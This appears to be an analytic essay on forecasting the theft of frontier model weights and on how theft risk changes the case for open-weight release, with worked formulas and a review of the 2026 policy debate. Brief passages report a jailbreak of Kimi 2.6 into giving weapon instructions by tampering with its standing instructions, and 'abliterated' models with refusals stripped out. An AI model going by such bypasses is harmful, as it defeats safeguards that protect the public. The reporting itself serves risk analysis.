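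AI helps defenders too, but model safeguards can block their work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated July's break-in, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked its reverse engineering, so it used open-weight models instead. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects model capabilities to improve faster than defences mature. Anthropic has little reason to invent this, since it sells the capabilities and has to run the defences, so improving AI capabilities should probably raise the estimate.

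Dean expected the leading weight files to reach eight terabytes by December 2026, about five times the size of Kimi K3. Developers of closed models don't publish file sizes, so those models may be much larger than Kimi K3, but if they are similar in size, file size protects them less than Dean assumed. The protection depends on how long a theft would take, which is the file size divided by the rate at which a thief can send data out unnoticed. In August, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among ten controls, although it withheld caveats on six of them.

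**More sites.** Anthropic also said in that report that it expects attackers to have more places to target as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. If each site carried an independent 1% risk a year, going from five sites to ten would raise the total annual risk from 4.9% to 9.6%. Controls applied at every site, such as requiring two people to approve any access to weights, would make the increase smaller.

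In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes two former US officials on what it would take to stop a state. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, listed isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer staff access. She thought the companies would need classified threat assessments and government expertise. She also warned that the stronger measures would slow development, which gives the companies a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that the labs could do much more themselves and "should frankly be required to". Neither the government help nor the requirement was yet in place. An estimator should lower the yearly figure when a government programme starts operating, since announcing it doesn't make any weights safer.

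A thief gains less from stealing a model as rival models catch up with it. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it still trails the best closed models overall. Companies that can copy a model's behaviour also have less reason to risk a break-in. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

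But the most valuable models may not be the ones on sale. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A public rival doesn't reduce the value of a stronger model that its developer keeps private. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* (in Chinese) summarises a December warning from the NSA that an adversary who stole or matched the AI labs' recent discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. The warning concerns the discoveries, but a model that helped to make them might be able to reproduce them, which would make its weights more valuable to steal. According to rud.is, Anthropic thinks that closing other routes, for instance by checking customers and blocking distillation, makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

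On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that the risk will rise, at least until governments do more. If each developer's yearly risk were 5%, 6% and then 7%, instead of a constant 5%, the three-year total assuming independence would rise from 54% to about 60%.

### Pooling estimates that disagree

Before pooling, convert every estimate to the same event and the same period. Suppose five people then give 2%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The median is 40% and the mean is 36%. A third method averages the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 60% probability has odds of 1.5, and a 2% probability has odds of about 0.02. The usual average here is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. It gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28%. (Adding the odds and dividing by five gives 42%, because odds above 1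 can be enormous and dominate the sum.)

The three methods differ mainly in how much weight they give the person who said 2%. The median doesn't depend on how far that answer is from the others, while the average of odds shifts a lot, because 2% is a much stronger claim than 10%. The average of odds would be the better choice if that person had seen a company's security logs, but much worse if they had misread the question, and a single answer of 0% would make the pooled estimate zero. For a handful of estimates from people whose knowledge is hard to check, the median is safer, with the average of odds alongside it. A large gap between the two is a reason to ask the outlier for their reasoning.

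Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts gave estimates, discussed the disputed points with a facilitator, and then gave estimates again. The researchers then sampled from each expert's ranges separately and combined the results, so the final spread reflected the experts' disagreement. The discussion removes misunderstandings but makes the second round of estimates less independent than the first.

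Correlated experts add less than their number suggests. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 27 people in the FAR.Labs poll had a correlation of 0.3, their combined estimate would be about as informative as that of three independent experts. Even a thousand respondents would be equivalent to no more than 3.3, because shared errors don't average out. The errors of people who read the same RAND report, work with one another and attend the same workshop could easily be that correlated. Language models are an extreme case, because running one model ten times gives something much closer to one opinion than to ten. When Murray and colleagues had models play the experts, the models' estimates of success rates were close to the humans', but the models predicted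 a smaller increase in the number of attacks from AI and were more confident.

Over three years, the FAR.Labs poll implies a 39% to 64% chance of theft, and the Metaculus question on any frontier lab implies 41% to 56%. Both ranges include the middle case or come close to it. This is weak support for the middle case, because the poll covers only theft by states, the Metaculus question covers only thefts and leaks that become known, and people who choose illustrative inputs have usually already seen the published numbers.

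### Writing the result so that somebody can check it

Nobody can score a forecast that includes undetected thefts. The estimator should therefore write down two probabilities, one for the event and one for its public trace. Using the previous section's illustrative chances of becoming known, 15% for a private theft and 95% for a leak, the middle case gives about a 16% chance that a theft in these three years becomes public. Allowing for some correlation between companies, the record might read:

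- **Date and evidence.** Made in December 2026, from public sources up to that month.
- **Forecast A, which nobody may ever be able to check.** About a 50% chance that the event happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029.
- **Forecast B, for scoring.** About a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2030, the developer or a government publicly confirms such a theft, or two major news organisations report it from named sources. The extra year allows for slow disclosure.
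- **Inputs.** The table of attempts and success rates, with the reason for each.
- **What would change it.** A confirmed attempt by a state, an independent SL4 rating for any of the five companies, or a developer moving its best model to many new sites.

The rules should also cover denials and delays. Early coverage of how contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview in April left open whether they had taken weights, so someone resolving a question in May would have had to guess. Anthropic's August report said that nobody had taken weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

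One outcome gives little evidence of how accurate forecast B is. Separate forecasts for each company and year can be checked against fifteen outcomes, though these are correlated. Forecasts of the inputs, such as whether any government will publicly report an attempt to steal a developer's weights in 2027, can be scored sooner.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Adding up probabilities | The total passes 100%, or 15 developer-years at 5% come to 75% |
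| Quoting one company's risk as the industry's | The figure doesn't change when the list of companies grows |
| Leaving out the chance that anyone tries | The estimate rests only on security levels, and a company nobody wants to rob scores as badly as a prime target |
| Counting one theft under two actors | Nobody can tell which row a bribed engineer belongs in |
| Averaging rates before compounding | The answer is far above the average of the separate cases, like 78% against 55% |
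| Pooling different events | A narrow event comes out likelier than a broad one that includes it |
| Counting old evidence twice | The estimate rises for an incident that the polled experts already knew about |
| Too much precision | The result has a decimal point and the inputs are guesses |
| Multiplying many small steps | The total shrinks every time someone describes the attack in more detail |

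A long chain of multiplied probabilities can look more rigorous than it is. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes Anthropic's estimate of the risk that AI helps someone make and use a novel biological weapon. For each threat actor, Anthropic put the chance of a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance of use, given success, at 5–20% per decade. Zvi asks how many actors there are and how many attempts each can make, and points out that Anthropic itself thinks the first step is probably already happening. The three ranges multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500, but the totals he quotes, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, are ten times as high. The calculation therefore seems to assume about ten actors or attempts, and that assumption matters as much as any of the three steps. A similar chain for weight theft would also leave out the other routes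 a thief could try after failing at one step.

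## Using the estimate to judge what open release adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should compare the harm it expects from publishing them with the harm it expects from keeping them secret. The second estimate should include harm from customers misusing the closed model and harm from theft, weighted by the probability that somebody steals the weights.

Let H_open be the harm expected from an open release, H_closed the harm expected if the weights never leave the developer, and H_thief the harm expected if a thief copies them and keeps them private. Let p_leak be the chance that an unauthorised copy becomes public, and p_private the chance of a theft after which no public copy appears. If the developer keeps the weights closed, the expected harm is

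p_leak × H_open + p_private × H_thief + (1 − p_leak − p_private) × H_closed

The marginal contribution of release is H_open minus that sum.

All three harms have to cover the same period. H_thief includes the ordinary misuse counted in H_closed, because the developer keeps selling access after the theft. If the stolen weights are kept private at first and later leak, the theft counts only under p_leak.

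### A worked example

Suppose H_open is 100, H_thief is 30 and H_closed is 5, in any common unit, with p_leak at 2% and p_private at 40%. The expected harm with closed weights is (0.02 × 100) + (0.40 × 30) + (0.58 × 5) = 16.9, so open release adds about 83. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when some of them change.

| Assumption | Expected harm if closed | Contribution of release |
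|---|---|---|
| No theft is possible | 5 | 95 |
| 2% leak, 40% private theft, H_thief = 30 | 16.9 | 83 |
| The same, with H_thief = 90 | 40.9 | 59 |
| All 42% counted as public releases | 44.9 | 55 |

The last row mistakenly treats a copy held by one intelligence service as if anyone could download it. This mistake can reverse a decision, because release also has benefits, which the formula leaves out. If somebody values those benefits at 70 units, publishing is worthwhile at a contribution of 55 but not at 83.

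A reader most worried about the state that steals the weights might set H_thief at 90. The mistake then makes little difference (59 against 55), because that state alone would do nearly all the harm the whole world could do with the weights.

It helps to divide the 100 units by who causes them. With H_thief at 30, 5 units happen through the closed product anyway, 25 come from the state that might have stolen the weights, and 70 come from everybody else. Release adds the state's 25 only if the state would not have obtained the weights by theft or leak, which has a 58% chance. It adds the other 70 unless there is a leak, so the chance is 98%:

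25 × 0.58 + 70 × 0.98 = 83.1

With H_thief at 90, the state's part is 85 and everybody else's is 10, and the same sum gives 59.1.

Private theft reduces only the state's part of the harm that release adds. If p_private rises to 90%, release still contributes about 71 for the reader who mainly fears criminals, but its contribution falls to about 17 for the reader who mainly fears the state. The calculation also assumes that only one state steals the weights. If release would give the weights to three other hostile governments too, their harm belongs with everybody else's, because one state's theft doesn't give the others access.

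### Which theft probability belongs in the formula

The middle case worked out earlier gives one developer a 14% chance of losing its newest weights over three years, and a group of five developers a 54% chance that at least one of them does. Either figure can be the right one for judging what open release adds, depending on how similar the models are.

If the model is far ahead of its rivals, only a theft from its developer would give a state the same abilities, so 14% is the better figure. If five companies have similar models, stealing from any one of them would give a state most of what it wants, so 54% is closer. In the middle case, about 9% of thefts become public leaks, which makes the chance of a leak roughly 1% for the single developer and 7% for the five.

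Switching from the one-developer figures to the five-developer figures lowers the contribution of release from about 90 to about 77 when H_thief is 30. When H_thief is 90, it falls from about 83 to about 48. So somebody who mainly fears criminals can be careless about the theft estimate, while somebody who mainly fears a state needs to get it right. (The middle case also includes thefts by criminals and insiders, so it somewhat overstates how often a state ends up with the weights.)

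### A later theft, and the next open model

The formula so far treats a theft as if it happened on the day the developer would otherwise have published. Real thefts take time, and a state that steals the weights a year later has gone a year without them. Suppose the harms build up evenly over three years and any theft happens exactly twelve months into that period. Release then contributes about 87 instead of 83, or about 71 instead of 59 if H_thief is 90.

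What an open release adds also depends on when somebody else publishes a model that is about as good. After that, people who want to do harm can use the other model, so the earlier release no longer adds anything. The next table keeps the harms spread evenly over three years and assumes that thefts occur at a steady rate, with the probability reaching 40% for private thefts and 2% for public ones by the end.

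| Months until a comparable open model | No theft | H_thief = 30 | H_thief = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 or more | 95 | 89 | 75 |
| 12 | 32 | 31 | 29 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If a comparable open model is six months away, accounting for theft changes the estimate of what open release adds by less than one-sixteenth, because theft is unlikely in that time. The estimate then depends far more on when the next open model is expected than on the probability of theft.

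Published guesses put that date quite close. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. But many of the leading open models are Chinese, and their successors may not be open. According to Tech Policy Press, the Chinese government embraces open models while also giving equal weight to security and control, and it hasn't decided how to balance them. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and the gap grew to a year, an American open release would add roughly twice as much.

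A government deciding whether to restrict every release within its reach can't treat the next open model's arrival date as fixed, the way a single company can, because the restriction would change that date.

### "They will steal it anyway"

In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known argument for open release based on the risk of theft. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent such a theft. He also thought that if all models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would probably have access to the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not.

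In the formula, this is a claim that p_private is high. If we accept it in full and raise the chance that the state gets the weights by some route to 100%, release still contributes about 69 units if everybody else accounts for 70, but only about 10 if the state accounts for 85. So the argument is a good answer to somebody who wants weights closed to keep them from China, which is the view Zuckerberg was answering, but a poor one to somebody worried about criminals or terrorists, who don't get a copy when an intelligence service steals one.

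Even for China, the probability of theft doesn't fully measure what open release adds. A company that always publishes its weights gives the Chinese state every version on the day it comes out, whereas after stealing one version of one model, the state may need to break in again for the next.

Meta's later conduct suggests that its case for open release never rested on theft alone. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). If the certainty of theft were enough to justify release, it would justify releasing the most powerful models first, since states want those most. Being careful about them only makes sense if H_open can be much larger than the harm from a theft. In August 2026 Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to do the same for a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 (Axios, 2026).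 Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

By then his main argument was about concentrated power. Axios reports that he sees one entity having too much control as the biggest risk from AI, and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* asks whether a few institutions will hold superintelligence or whether it will be a tool for everyone. Someone who accepts this argument could think that one state having a private copy is more dangerous than everyone having one, because nobody else could match that state. H_thief would then be larger than H_open, and release could reduce harm overall.

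With p_private at 40%, release breaks even when H_thief reaches about 238, more than twice the harm of open release. With p_private at 80%, it breaks even at about 121. This is the only version of the argument in which a high theft probability can reverse the answer, but it needs a strong premise. The American developer still has its copy after a theft, so one has to believe that a world where a hostile state and a few American companies have the model is much worse than a world where everyone does. The thumb drive argument gives no evidence for that.

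### What release is compared with

Two publications from 2024 set out the comparison that most later writers use. Neither makes theft part of it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the amount by which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They ask anyone who claims a risk to work through six steps:

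1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. They add that this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk.

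Theft fits most naturally into the fourth step, where Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives, such as a closed model that customers use over the internet, and warn against assuming that such a model is safe. They mean that its safeguards may be weak, but theft of the weights is another way a closed model can fail. An analyst who follows their method should therefore compare open release with a closed model that has some chance of being stolen.

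Their discussion of Meta's LLaMA comes close to doing this. They argue that restrictions on who may download a model are so hard to enforce that its weights may effectively be public. In the formula, p_leak could be 90% for a developer that sends full copies to hundreds of approved researchers. Publishing the weights outright would then add less than 10 units, so the earlier decision to hand out copies would have mattered much more.

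Their two worked cases also show why the theft estimate matters for some harms and not others. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made of real people without their consent. Individuals make those images, often of people they know, with models that can run on a laptop. No state is involved, so the probability of private theft is irrelevant. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. The attackers there range from lone hackers to states, and well-resourced attackers already had such tools. Part of that risk comes from attackers who might steal a model, so the theft estimate matters here. But the finding dates from early 2024, and AI models have become far better at hacking since then.

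NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) sets a stricter test. A risk counts as marginal only if it differs in size between open and closed versions of such models, is greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and comes from future releases, beyond what people can already do with public weights. The last condition is the reason for the timing table above. NTIA also suggested that the government track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it.

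The formula can be applied separately to each of the risks NTIA considered. Under public safety, NTIA asked whether open weights would help hackers, or help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under geopolitics, it asked whether rival states would use American open models in their military and intelligence work, and so get around the limits on chip exports. A 40% chance that such a state steals the weights and keeps them private reduces the geopolitical risk that open release adds by about two-fifths, but doesn't reduce the added risk from non-experts.

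OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted government-linked groups using ChatGPT for hacking, and the agency noted that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. Such use raises H_closed, which is another reason why open release might add less in the hands of states. But OpenAI could ban those accounts, whereas nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy.

NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The same holds for theft. A theft may reduce the harm that a release adds, but the developer is still responsible for any harm the release does add.

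### The exchange of summer 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and the Trump administration considered acting against open-source models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies replied with a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

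The letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail". In the formula, a breach raises p_private or p_leak, while misuse raises H_closed.

Misuse of closed models is a stronger point than theft. Doubling the chance of private theft from 40% to 80% lowers the contribution of release from 83 to 73. Raising H_closed from 5 to 40, while a thief still adds 25 units, lowers it to 49. Anyone arguing that closed models give little protection should therefore focus less on theft and more on showing that criminals already get what they want from ChatGPT or Claude.

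The evidence on what open release adds is mixed. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a security company, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard did this by interfering with the model's standing instructions, and people often persuade closed models to ignore their rules too. CBS also reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". The term means that someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse, which requires having its weights.

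The letter also argues that open models help defenders find and repair flaws, which would make H_open small in the formula. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing a defence would take years at best.

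Amodei describes two separate fears, and he doesn't use theft to argue for or against open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He writes that whether those models have open weights is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services. His secondary fear is that models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or won't behave as intended. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because the developer loses control over how they are used.

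His secondary fear is mostly about harm by actors other than the state, so a high probability of private theft would do little to weaken it. His main fear is about harm by the state, so theft ought to matter a great deal there. But he also says that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. If so, stealing or downloading an American model gains China a few months. How much harm that does depends on whether a lead of a few months could become permanent, and his concern about permanent superiority suggests that he wouldn't dismiss that possibility.

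Amodei opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, and the formula supports him on one narrow point. Once a model is public, p_leak is effectively 100%, and restricting its legal use doesn't take it away from criminals. He called instead for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. These tests would directly measure H_open and H_closed, which others in the debate mostly assume.

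Alexander, writing in August, called himself neutral. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but thinks the damage will start small and frighten governments into a ban long before it becomes catastrophic. He argues similarly that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that the first deaths would bring a political reaction. The main weakness, which he concedes, is that biological attacks are rare and AI moves fast, so nobody may try one between those two points.

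Another weakness in his argument is that a ban stops the next release but doesn't disable the copies people already have. The argument is therefore a reason to expect less harm from models that developers haven't yet published, but only a weak reason to expect less from the model that causes the scandal.

His essay doesn't discuss theft, but theft affects its argument in two ways. He takes comfort in the six months during which closed models could be used to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. A public leak would end that period immediately, but this is a small correction, because in the middle case the chance that any of the five developers suffers such a leak in a given six months is only about 1%. The chance of some theft in the same period is about 12%, and a private thief would have the model while everyone else was still preparing.

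The expected political reaction also depends on people seeing the harm. Victims notice when criminals empty their bank accounts, but an intelligence service that stole a model would try to leave no sign of it, and so would not provoke the reaction Alexander expects. His case for waiting therefore applies to most of H_open but little of H_thief.

### Where the disagreement lies

The next table starts from the worked example and changes one thing at a time. The last row uses the timing table's assumptions.

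| Change | Contribution of release |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Private theft 80% likely instead of 40% | 73 |
| Public leak 20% likely instead of 2% | 66 |
| H_thief 90 instead of 30 | 59 |
| H_closed 40 instead of 5, with the thief adding the same 25 | 49 |
| H_open 50 instead of 100, with H_thief unchanged | 34 |
| Comparable open model after six months | 16 |

The order of the rows depends on the sizes chosen for the changes, so it proves little by itself. Still, people who sign opposing letters could agree exactly on the chance of theft and disagree about open release. Amodei and the companies behind the July letter differ over whether open weights help attackers or defenders more, which is a dispute about H_open. Alexander's neutrality depends on the six-month gap and on how governments would react. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument is the only one of these that depends mainly on theft, and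 it also depends on the state being the danger.

A high probability of theft considerably weakens the case against open release when the likely thief is the actor whose misuse is feared, the theft would happen soon, no comparable open model is about to appear, and the developer can do little to prevent the theft. If the expected thefts are public leaks, it weakens the case against release whatever the feared harm. A private theft barely changes the case when the feared harm would come from many small actors.

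A developer could also keep its complete model secret and publish a version without the dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer, and NTIA considered weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, while noting how little anyone knew about which safeguards work. If such a method worked, a thief could take the complete model whether or not the weakened version was public. The theft terms would therefore cancel, and release would add only the harm done by the weakened version.

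### Theft as a reason for better security

The obvious reply to "they will steal it anyway" is that a developer who believes this should protect the weights better. The formula can be used to estimate how much this would help if, for example, stronger security cut the chance of private theft from 40% to 10% and changed nothing else.

| | H_thief = 30 | H_thief = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, closed, 40% private theft | 16.9 | 40.9 |
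| Expected harm, closed, 10% private theft | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| Expected harm, open release | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution of release at 40% | 83 | 59 |
| Contribution of release at 10% | 91 | 85 |

Security is worth 7.5 units to the reader who mainly fears criminals and 25.5 to the reader who mainly fears the state. The people most persuaded by the theft argument therefore have the most to gain from security that would make it false. If the second reader values the benefits of release at 70, the decision depends on security. That reader should publish if the chance of private theft is 40%, but not if it is below about 27%.

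Better security can lower the probability of theft, but the strongest protection slows development and probably needs government help. The developer has to use the probability it expects with the security it will actually have during the months that matter, even if it would prefer a lower figure such as 10%. If it has no realistic way to get below 35%, the possibility of better security barely changes the estimate of what open release adds.

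The order of the decisions favours the reply, however, because a company can publish its weights after keeping them closed but can't take them back after publishing. If it waits a year, it will know more about the model's dangers and its own security. In the meantime, researchers, small companies and defenders go without the model, and the weights may be stolen. But in the middle case, the risk of theft from a single developer over one year is 5%, which is a small chance of losing control of weights that publication would certainly give away.
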